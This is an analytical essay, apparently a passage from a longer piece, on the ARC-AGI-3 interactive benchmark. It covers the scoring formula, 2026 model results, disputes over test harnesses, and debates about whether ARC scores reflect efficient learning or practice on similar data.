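The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Every turn, the player takes one action and receives a new grid, or several in a row if something on the screen is moving. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so quick reactions don't help.

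Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that this calls for:

- exploration, or acting in order to get information
- modelling, or turning observations into an account of the game that predicts what will happen next
- goal-setting, or working out what to aim for when nobody has named a target
- planning and execution, or finding a series of actions that reaches the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens

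The grid puzzles mainly test modelling.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels add mechanics that the player must combine with those from earlier levels. The games assume core knowledge plus some basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing. They leave out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go".

To keep the games varied, the designers treated two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule compares program lengths much as Chollet's formal definition does, so it is a modest exception to Hernández-Orallo's complaint that the ARC tests make no use of that formalism.

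The foundation tested the candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, usually with ten people per game, and kept only games that at least two people finished. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. As with ARC-AGI-2, "Humans score 100%" therefore means that each game was solved by someone, not that most people would solve it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers solved one public game, but only 6 of 12 solved another, tr87.

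### Playing ls20

The games have four-character names because descriptive names would give away the idea. One public game is ls20, which the podcaster Tim Scarfe calls Locksmith in an interview with its best-known players, the company Tufa Labs.

The first screen shows a maze from above, with a small block and a framed pattern inside it. The screen also shows another pattern in the bottom corner, and a bar. After a few key presses, the player learns that four keys move the block up, down, left and right, that walls stop it, and that the bar shrinks with every move. The player loses one of three lives when the bar runs out.

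The framed pattern looks as if it might be an exit, but it doesn't open. A tile elsewhere in the maze rotates the pattern in the corner when the block passes over it. A player who notices this can guess that the corner pattern is a key and the framed one a lock. The player then has to step on the tile until the two match, and go to the exit before the bar runs out. Later levels add tiles that change the key in other ways and pick-ups that refill the bar, so the player has to plan a route.

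According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a player who pressed keys at random would win the first level once in 355 tries. The designers accepted some lucky wins on opening levels, but they wanted random play to succeed at most once in 10,000 tries on later levels.

### The formula

The score is called relative human action efficiency. For level $l$ of game $e$, let $r_{l,e}$ be the human baseline divided by the number of actions the agent took to complete the level. An agent that matches the baseline has a ratio of 1, and a slower one has less. The score for the level is

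$$S_{l,e} = \left[\min(r_{l,e},\ 1.15)\right]^2$$

The baseline is the median number of actions used by people who completed the level on their first attempt at the game. If two counts are in the middle, the foundation takes the higher one, so with four or five finishers the baseline is the third-lowest count.

Because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent for the level instead of 50. The cap of 1.15 prevents a single lucky exploit, such as finishing a level in two actions when the baseline is 20, from dominating the result.

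Later levels count for more, because an agent can sometimes get through the early ones by chance. If a game has $n$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E_e = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_{l,e}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Unfinished levels score zero. The first fraction is a ceiling, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The final result is the plain average over all the games. To limit costs, the testers stop an agent that has used five times the baseline on a level.

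Suppose a game has five levels, with these baselines and results:

| Level | Baseline | Agent's actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.25, capped at 1.15 | 1.32 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Stopped at 250 | – | 0 | 5 | 0 |

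The contributions add up to 6.63 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 44 per cent. The ceiling for completing four of the five levels is 10/15, or 67 per cent, and does not affect this score. A test that only counted completed levels would have given 80 per cent. If the agent had finished the last level in 100 actions, twice the baseline, its score would have risen to 53 per cent.

(The technical report is not quite consistent about its own formula. Its text limits a level score to 115 per cent, but the equation squares the cap, which gives 132. It also requires at least six levels per game and then describes the weights for five. In the example above, the lower limit would change the result from 44 to 43 per cent.)

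The foundation had instead scored the 2025 preview by the number of levels completed, with actions only as a tiebreaker, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). A single game could run to 96,000 steps. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried a large number of them. Dries Smit, who built it, told Scarfe that this approach collapsed once the organizers started scoring action efficiency.

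### Why count actions?

Every action in ARC-AGI-3 returns an observation, so the number of actions roughly measures what Chollet's definition calls experience. The test therefore comes close to scoring solvers by how much feedback they need, as Chollet had wanted in 2019. Before its release, Chollet and colleagues wrote that they hoped the metric would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI.

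The count is still rough. An action that reveals nothing counts the same as one that reveals the whole rule, and the total includes moves the player makes after understanding everything. Suppose a level takes 40 moves for someone who already knows the game. If a person finishes in 50 actions and an agent in 80, the person used 10 to explore and the agent used 40. The agent needed four times as much exploration, but scores 39 per cent. With the same amounts of exploration on a level that requires only 5 moves, the person would take 15 actions and the agent 45, and the agent would score 11 per cent. The foundation has estimates of the fewest moves each game requires, so it could try to separate exploration from necessary moves, but the score combines them.

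Like Chollet's formula, the score leaves out computation, so reasoning, tool calls and anything else done between moves are not counted. Unlike his formula, it does not adjust for what a system knew beforehand, so a low action count may not show efficient learning overall.

A more common complaint is that the 100 per cent mark is higher than "human level" suggests. A person who finishes every level but takes one and a half times as many actions as the baseline scores 44 per cent. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's own gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed. If only two of ten people complete the last level of a hard game, the baseline for that level is the second-best result of the ten, and the last level carries the most weight. This isn't a flaw if the aim is to compare AI with capable people,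 but the headline "humans 100 per cent, AI under 1 per cent" overstates the gap between AI and the average person.

The cut-off at five times the baseline may matter more than the foundation thinks. *ARC-AGI-3* calls its effect negligible, because an agent that slow would get less than 4 per cent for the level anyway. But levels come in sequence, so an agent cut off on one level presumably scores nothing on the later ones. For example, an agent might need six times the baseline on level 2 of a five-level game, then understand the game and match the baseline on every other level. It would score 87 per cent without the cut-off and 7 per cent with it. A test of learning should be able to detect such an agent, though there were probably few of them in 2026.

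### From 0.5 to 30 per cent

At launch, four leading models scored between 0.10 and 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave 0.26 per cent for frontier AI in general. Opus 4.8 later raised the record to 1.5 per cent, which cost more than $10,000 for the 55 games.

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined the models' reasoning to find out why they failed. It wrote down a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it. In one kind of failure, a model beat a level without learning how the game worked, so it had nothing useful to apply to the next level.

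GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent on 9 July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July. Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated the games into algebraic notation, including equations for reflections, which the foundation's testers had not seen a model do.

### What the standard harness threw away

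The launch prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that it should reply with an action. The model had no tools. On each turn, the harness gave it the recent grids and its own earlier replies but deleted the private reasoning behind those replies, where a reasoning model does most of its problem-solving. The model could carry an idea into later turns only by writing it in a reply, and the foundation later reworded the prompt to invite this more clearly.

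The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the text passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. People take about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so a model that needed as many could lose the record of the level's start before finishing it.

OpenAI drew attention to both settings on 29 July. Its engineers had watched GPT-5.6 Sol spend a long time on every move and make little progress, much as the foundation had seen with earlier models. They concluded that the model had to work out the game from scratch each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the score on the public games to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

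This gives a different explanation for some of the failures the foundation found in the spring. A model that beats a level but can't explain how may be bad at learning from its play, or the harness may have deleted what it learned. The foundation couldn't tell from its records which was the cause, because it had tested every model under similar conditions.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the dispute, because Anthropic's Opus 5 had taken the record five days before. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes an unsound comparison between OpenAI's 38.3 per cent on the public games and Opus 5's 30.2 per cent on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones even with the official harness. A fairer complaint was that the foundation may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface, without features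 that Anthropic's already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead came from the test software.

In reply, Chollet conceded that companies could use general settings available to every customer, but said that a harness built for the benchmark, or one containing knowledge of its format, was not allowed. He accepted that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if the foundation reported the settings and the cost.

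### Schema and other harnesses

OpenAI's two settings only improved the model's memory. Other developers went further and changed how the model approached a game. The most ambitious of the summer's harnesses was Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, compare to the way a physicist works. It has the model do roughly this:

1. Decide which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
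2. Write a program that predicts how each action will change them.
3. Run the program on the moves made so far, compare its predictions with what happened, and fix it.
4. Look for a winning plan inside the program, then carry it out in the real game, and revise the program if something unexpected happens.

This is program synthesis with a refinement loop, applied to a game instead of a pair of grids. It suits the scoring rule well because testing a plan inside the program uses no actions in the game.

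With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35 per cent on the public games. The same model, with unchanged weights, had scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98 per cent.

Those scores are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. If half of all runs scored 100 and half scored 60, the true average would be 80, but rerunning the low-scoring games once would raise the reported average to 90. The human baseline also measures first attempts, so second runs aren't directly comparable to it. Still, reruns can't account for most of the increase from 38 to 95.

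Public-set scores have a more basic weakness, because anyone can study the games in advance. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a program that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human moves. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists harness results that outsiders submit. An adapted version of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with memory and code tools, scored 5.2 per cent at a cost of $2,912, while a system that kept updating its weights from game to game scored 63.1 per cent for $4,788.

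In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO agent system had raised Opus 5's score from 30 per cent to 100. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler design, in which the agent keeps the full history in a log file and looks up the parts it needs. The research behind it found that this design used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and a similar harness, for about the same score. So writing the game as a program may not be necessary if the model can look up its own history.

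### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was testing with two harnesses, which it calls Standard and Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter uses the model provider's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and to summarize long histories. These are essentially the two settings OpenAI had asked for.

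ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. They cover the 55 semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
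| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning usually raised the cost of running the grid puzzles, but it lowered the cost of the ARC-AGI-3 games because Astra finished them in fewer actions and so made fewer calls to the model. Reasoning effort made a difference of 24 points with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. A plausible reason is that a model without access to its earlier reasoning has to redo the work each turn, and extra effort helps it do so, while a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to redo it.

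Astra was still expensive, at about $340 per game for the 99.9 per cent run. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 per session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so a solved game cost around $20.

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. This figure must come from runs with the adapter, because an agent that beat the baseline so often would score far above 62.7. It is also a stronger result than the 99.9 per cent score, since an agent can score nearly 100 just by matching the baseline.

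The foundation's testers noticed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into what they call compact symbolic world models. It wrote the mechanics down as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan moves. In ls20, for example, it might note that the tile turns the key by 90 degrees and that the exit opens when key and lock match. One line like that replaces dozens of grids of 4,096 cells each, and the player can use it to plan a whole route before moving.

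That is close to what Schema makes a model do, but nobody had told Astra to do it. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted in the spring that the best general ideas from harness research would move into the models. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which began as a trick that users applied from outside and ended up inside o1. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained Astra on anything like this, so the notes could be the model's own discovery or a habit it picked up from training on similar tasks.

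### One harness for everyone, or each company's own?

The foundation wants its scores to reflect a model's general ability, not the ingenuity of people who built software for the test. Its human testers started without a briefing, strategies or tools, and it wants AI to start the same way. A common harness also lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms, at least formally.

The main evidence came from an experiment before launch, in which researchers built harnesses around three public games, including ls20, and the foundation then ran them on the other public games. The results were uneven. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of tr87, but stayed at 0 on another game. The foundation concluded that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

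That seems too strong. tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had built the harness for, yet the harness seems to have helped the model reach 97.1 per cent on it. The foundation also took the result as proof that the way it passed information to models was not holding them back. But the Duke harness let the model run code to search its own history, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that poor access to that history was holding the models back quite a lot.

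The companies argue that no test measures a model by itself. The foundation wrote in April that official scores would not use a harness, but any program that passes grids to a model is a harness, and deleting the model's reasoning is as much a choice as keeping it. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. NVIDIA argues more broadly that the surrounding system deserves as much attention as the model, because it determines what context the model gets, which tools it can use and what it remembers. Both companies sell what they are defending, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

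OpenAI has the better argument about memory. Preserved reasoning contains no information about ARC, and OpenAI offers it to every customer, so it meets the foundation's requirement that a system should not be specially prepared for the test. Schema is a harder case. It contains no solutions to particular games, but its developers, with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, decided that it should treat a game as a program to write, test and plan with. In the terms of the 2019 paper, that decision is prior knowledge from the developers, so a score with Schema partly measures the developers.

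The standard harness still measures a useful skill. To do well with it, a model has to judge which of its conclusions will matter later and write them down, like someone who must carry on from their own notes after every move. But this skill is different from learning a game, and a low score doesn't show which of the two the model lacks.

### The standings in December 2026

Which company is ahead now depends on the harness. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2 per cent on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 per cent, but that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent with an adapter. The foundation's results table confirms the 100 per cent score. The table gives one score per model without naming the harness, and lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, presumably with an adapter.

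| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

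The adapter scores are too close to the maximum to be much use for comparing models. The standard scores still distinguish the models, and they have also risen, from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in eight months, so better memory can't fully explain the progress.

Smaller and cheaper models remain far behind on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A DeepSeek model from October scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent respectively. Being good at the grid puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at the games, though these models may not have had an adapter.

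The offline contest permits harnesses, and Tufa Labs won it with 72.56 per cent on the private games, according to Faisal. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. An earlier Tufa Labs entry, "The Duck", won a mid-year prize in June. According to ARC Prize, it ran an open model with 27 billion parameters, which played by writing and running Python and stored the state of the game in variables. The system dropped its oldest messages, much as the foundation's harness had done. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and that most of its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the board as an image.

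The contest result is the best evidence so far that a harness can help on games its designers have never seen, because it comes from the private set. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the best-paper prize for a method that records everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness, which the foundation had used in the spring as its example of why such software doesn't generalize.

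## Whether the scores show efficient learning

By December 2026, the best systems had scored above 90 per cent on all three ARC tests. Under Chollet's definition, this could mean that they learn very well from a few examples, or that they already knew most of what the puzzles require. Evidence for either explanation comes from signs of what the models trained on, the rules they give for their answers, and small solvers whose training data is known.

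### Practice that hidden puzzles can't detect

While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning referred to a green target and a magenta pattern. The model had received only rows of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but ARC's own displays show 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. That seems right, since even someone who knew the ten colours would have only a one in 90 chance of guessing the colours of both digits correctly.

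The colour code is all over the internet, so the model could have learned it without seeing any hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues suspect a subtler problem, which they call knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training items and fails on new ones, so a hidden test exposes it. But if the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model with enough practice on similar material can do well on both and still do badly on puzzles that differ more. The foundation believes this is happening on the first two tests, but can't tell whether the companies intend it or how much it raises scores.

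An experiment by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every rule unchanged. GPT-5.2's score, averaged over two runs, fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted the model to the digits.

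However, some of the loss may be unrelated to ARC. Models often read rows of digits in tables and code, but rarely read rows of punctuation. When Mirchandani and colleagues tested a much older model with random symbols, its number of correct answers fell by almost half. The score of 65 per cent is still well above the 48 per cent that people average on the same puzzles with one attempt.

The winners of the 2025 contest openly trained their systems on synthetic puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues point out that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of these examples to reach 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and conclude that reasoning "remains knowledge-bound". NVARC used 3.26 million training examples, including altered copies, or more than 100,000 for each hidden puzzle it solved. The people tested on the puzzles in San Diego needed no special training.

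Commercial companies don't publish comparable figures. Vakde thinks their models' scores now depend mainly on how much synthetic ARC data they train on after pretraining. He argues that if this later training had given models a general ability to reason, a model that did well on ARC-AGI-1 would automatically have done well on ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while the average person scored about the same on both. That is decent evidence that o3's ability was narrow in 2025. It is weaker evidence about later models, which do well on both tests. Vakde is also guessing about the synthetic data.

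The usual reply is that each hidden puzzle still has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from about three examples. Chollet and colleagues partly accept this, crediting reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" and an ability to adapt to tasks somewhat outside the models' existing knowledge.

Newly made puzzles support the reply. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles and tested open models released before the puzzles existed. Qwen3-32B solved 10.5 per cent of the test grids, while Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and slightly smaller model from the same company, solved 63.5 per cent. Leaked answers can't explain that difference, but practice on similar puzzles could, so the reply counters the charge of memorizing answers but not the charge of heavy practice.

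### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get a puzzle right without finding the rule its designer had in mind. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-type puzzles from 2023. The set covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), an early study using them, found that people did much better than the best models of the time.

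By 2025 the gap in scores had closed, at least when models received the grids as text. So Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models for the rule as well as the answer grid, and compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study. They sorted the rules into three groups: intended rules, unintended rules that still fit every example, and rules that don't fit every example.

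In one puzzle, each input is a short row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. A typical person wrote that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that appear least often, sorted them by their code numbers and chose the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary.

| Solver | Grids shown as | Correct answers | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
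|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| People | Images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

(The models could run Python code in all these tests. The last three columns don't always add up to 100, because some rules were missing or too unclear to sort.)

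About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers to tasks given as text came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. Leaving out the nearly one-fifth of people's rules that were unclear raises the human figure to about 9 per cent.

If only correct answers with the intended rule count, people probably overtake o3. o3's score drops to 55 per cent of all the test grids. People's score drops to about two thirds if their unclear rules were as good as the clear ones, or to 54 per cent in the unlikely case that every unclear rule was bad.

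Figures from Beger and colleagues show that o3's unintended rules generalized much worse than the intended ones. When o3 used the intended rule, it got the test grid right about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent when it used an unintended one. Since the tests are supposed to measure generalization, this is a reason to count an unintended rule as a fault, even though it fits every example and nobody told the model which of several fitting rules to prefer.

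With images, accuracy instead understates how often the models found the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid in 29 per cent of cases but stated the intended rule in 40 per cent, and for Gemini the figures were 6 and 24 per cent. The models often understood the rule but failed to produce the correct grid, sometimes because they misjudged its size. This fits the earlier evidence that trouble reading grids had held language models back.

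The comparison with people isn't perfect. People saw pictures, so they had no code numbers to mislead them, and nobody has checked what rules they would write if they saw only digits. A model's stated rule may also differ from whatever produced its answer, although the two matched in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. The three models are also old, and no one appears to have sorted the rules of the models that score above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the same way.

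In a 2026 follow-up, Mondorf and colleagues looked for shortcuts without asking models to state their rules. Each of their new puzzles has ten test grids, so a rule that works by luck on one will probably fail on another. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. It solved 83 per cent of grids that involved finding centres, but only 33 per cent for counting and 36 per cent for comparing objects.

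Getting ten out of ten also depends partly on care. A solver that always knows the rule but slips on one grid in 20 would get all ten right only 60 per cent of the time. The study gives no human score, so it is hard to say how bad 23 per cent is.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the numbers inside the models while they processed a puzzle. Puzzles that call for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring something, tended to produce similar internal patterns, even when the grids looked quite different. This suggests the models form some abstractions, though the researchers haven't shown that the models use them to reach their answers.

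### Pretraining, evolution and childhood

People disagree about whether pretraining should count as experience when they compare models with humans.

On one view, all of a model's pretraining counts as experience. A child has heard or read about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times as many words. By that standard, a model that learns a puzzle from three examples after so much training is not a quick learner. Vakde says that language models are not sample-efficient "in any way". He also objects to the foundation leaving pretraining out of its cost charts, because enough training can make almost any test familiar.

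On the other view, a baby shouldn't be compared with a network with random parameters, because the baby inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. An adult attempting an ARC puzzle has also spent decades handling objects and playing games. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining a "crappy evolution". If pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood, the fair comparison starts when the person and the model first see the puzzle. They then get the same examples, and the best models solve more puzzles than the average person.

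The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, which is more than all the text used to train a typical large model. By that count, children don't learn from less data than models do.

Chollet's formal definition counts only information relevant to the solution, so most of the 15 trillion tokens would add nothing to a model's experience with coloured grids. But the definition can count the same information again when it is repeated, and language models generally have to be trained on a fact many times before they can use it reliably. Nobody has calculated their efficiency on this measure, but it is probably poor, though by much less than a factor of 100,000.

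Similarly, the definition considers how much of the solution a newborn already has, not how long evolution took to provide it. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, while a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes in a common format. So evolution can't have passed on anything like the contents of the internet. But this doesn't settle whether the newborn or the model starts closer to solving an ARC puzzle, because the rule for a puzzle might take only a few hundred bits to encode.

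The comparison with evolution seems reasonable for general knowledge that the tests already assume, such as what an object is or how to count. The comparison is a weak justification for practice on ARC-type puzzles, because neither evolution nor childhood gives people practice on 100,000 coloured grids. Under the definition, such practice lowers a system's intelligence score whether it counts as priors or as experience.

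### Solvers with little or no outside data

CompressARC had no pretraining, so the dispute over pretraining doesn't apply to it. The network scored 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 using only each puzzle's own examples. In *arc agi without pretraining*, Liao and Gu present it as evidence that compressing data can by itself produce intelligent behaviour.

Vakde's small Transformer scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 when he trained it on many puzzles together, but only 20 per cent when he trained it on each puzzle separately. Two quite different designs therefore reached about the same score from a single puzzle's examples. More than half of Vakde's 44 per cent depended on material from other puzzles.

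Both of those results come from public puzzles, which the designers could study. The foundation has tested another small network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), on semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Small networks of this type are also larger than people often say. Vakde points out that the Tiny Recursive Model's count of 7 million parameters excludes more than 100 million numbers that it trains as labels for individual puzzles, which makes it "more like a lookup table".

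These scores are much better evidence about learning than a commercial model's, since so little else can explain them. They are far below the average person's on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't prove that people learn more efficiently. People start with more priors than these networks do, and those priors could explain the whole difference.

An experiment by Mondorf and colleagues shows how prior knowledge and examples can substitute for each other. They trained a network with 18 million parameters from scratch on their 1,600 new puzzles.

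| Solver | Examples per puzzle | Test grids solved | Puzzles with all ten grids solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no pretraining | 3 | 17.6% | 2% |
| Small network, no pretraining | 24 | 77.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, pretrained | 3 | 63.5% | 23.2% |

With eight times as many examples, the small network overtook every pretrained model in the study. So on these puzzles, fewer than 21 extra examples per puzzle were enough to make up for everything Qwen had learned beforehand. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the trade-off between priors and experience that Chollet's formula describes. It would be interesting to know how many examples people need to solve the same puzzles as reliably.

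### Is trying combinations a form of intelligence?

A different objection is that ARC rewards a kind of search that wouldn't work elsewhere. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Every ARC rule is a combination of operations from a small, known set, such as moving, counting and mirroring.
2. A solver can check any combination against the examples before it answers.
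3. So a solver with enough computing power can succeed by trying a huge number of combinations, most of them poor.
4. o3 got its high score this way.
5. Most real problems don't come with a list of operations or a free way to test solutions.
6. So o3's score is not evidence of intelligence.

Their examples of real problems include working an unfamiliar coffee machine, where the wrong buttons spoil the drink, and driving, where a mistake can cause a serious accident. They add that the hard part of many problems is finding a useful representation, which an ARC puzzle already provides.

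The first two steps are largely right about the grid puzzles, and brute-force search did solve many of them in 2020. The fourth step is doubtful. Pfister and Jud rely on Chollet's speculation about how o3 searched, but o3 solved three quarters of the puzzles with six samples per puzzle of about 56,000 tokens each, enough to try perhaps dozens of rules. Chains of four operations from Wind's library of 142 functions allow about 400 million combinations, so a solver that succeeds after a few dozen must be very good at choosing what to try. Mass trial doesn't explain that ability, which could come from practice or from intelligence.

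AlexNot, a symbolic solver by Case and Danger that does work by trying combinations, provides another test. It got 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. More computing time might raise that score, but it is far below the best commercial model's 95.8 per cent.

Pfister and Jud would prefer a test with many unfamiliar worlds, in which a system has to work out how things behave while pursuing a goal. They suggest a simulated Mars and a four-dimensional gas planet. ARC-AGI-3, where every wasted action lowers the score, is a modest version of this idea. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write symbolic notes, the kind of representation that Pfister and Jud say a grid puzzle provides ready-made. Their objection is therefore much weaker against the 2026 results than against o3's. Part of it still applies, because a player can restart a level after a mistake, which a driver can't do after an accident.

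### Kinds of efficiency compared

People who call a system "efficient" may mean that it uses few examples or actions, or little computation, money or training data. Current systems use some of these more efficiently than people do, and others far less efficiently. Chollet's definition concerns examples and training data.

| Kind of efficiency | Best available comparison | Who is ahead | What nobody appears to have measured |
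|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Both see the same few examples in ARC-AGI-2. The best model solves 95.8% and the average person perhaps 50–65%. | Models, if earlier practice doesn't count | How the scores of people and models change with more or fewer examples |
| Actions | GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, apparently with a provider adapter. | The best models | Actions spent on exploring, apart from those the level requires anyway |
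| Computation | A brain runs on about 20 watts, or one watt-hour for a three-minute puzzle. Companies don't publish the energy their models use per puzzle. | Unknown | Energy or calculations per puzzle for the leading models |
| Money | On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 61.4% at 4 cents per puzzle, and people received at least $5 for each one they solved. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra cost about $340 per game and people about $20. | Models on the grid puzzles, people on the games | The share of training costs that belongs to each puzzle or game |
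| Training data | A 13-year-old has met about 100 million words, and a large model more than 10 trillion. | People, by a factor of about 100,000 in words | How much of either helps with the puzzles, which is what the definition counts |

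## How sceptics and advocates of scaling read the results

In his June 2024 debate with Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet argued that larger language models would not lead to general intelligence, and the ARC scores were among his best evidence. Language models have since beaten all three tests. Chollet still thinks he was right about scaling, but advocates of scaling can cite the same results as support for their view. This is partly because "scaling" can mean larger pretraining runs or more computation of any kind, and partly because Chollet's claim is narrower now than it was in 2024.

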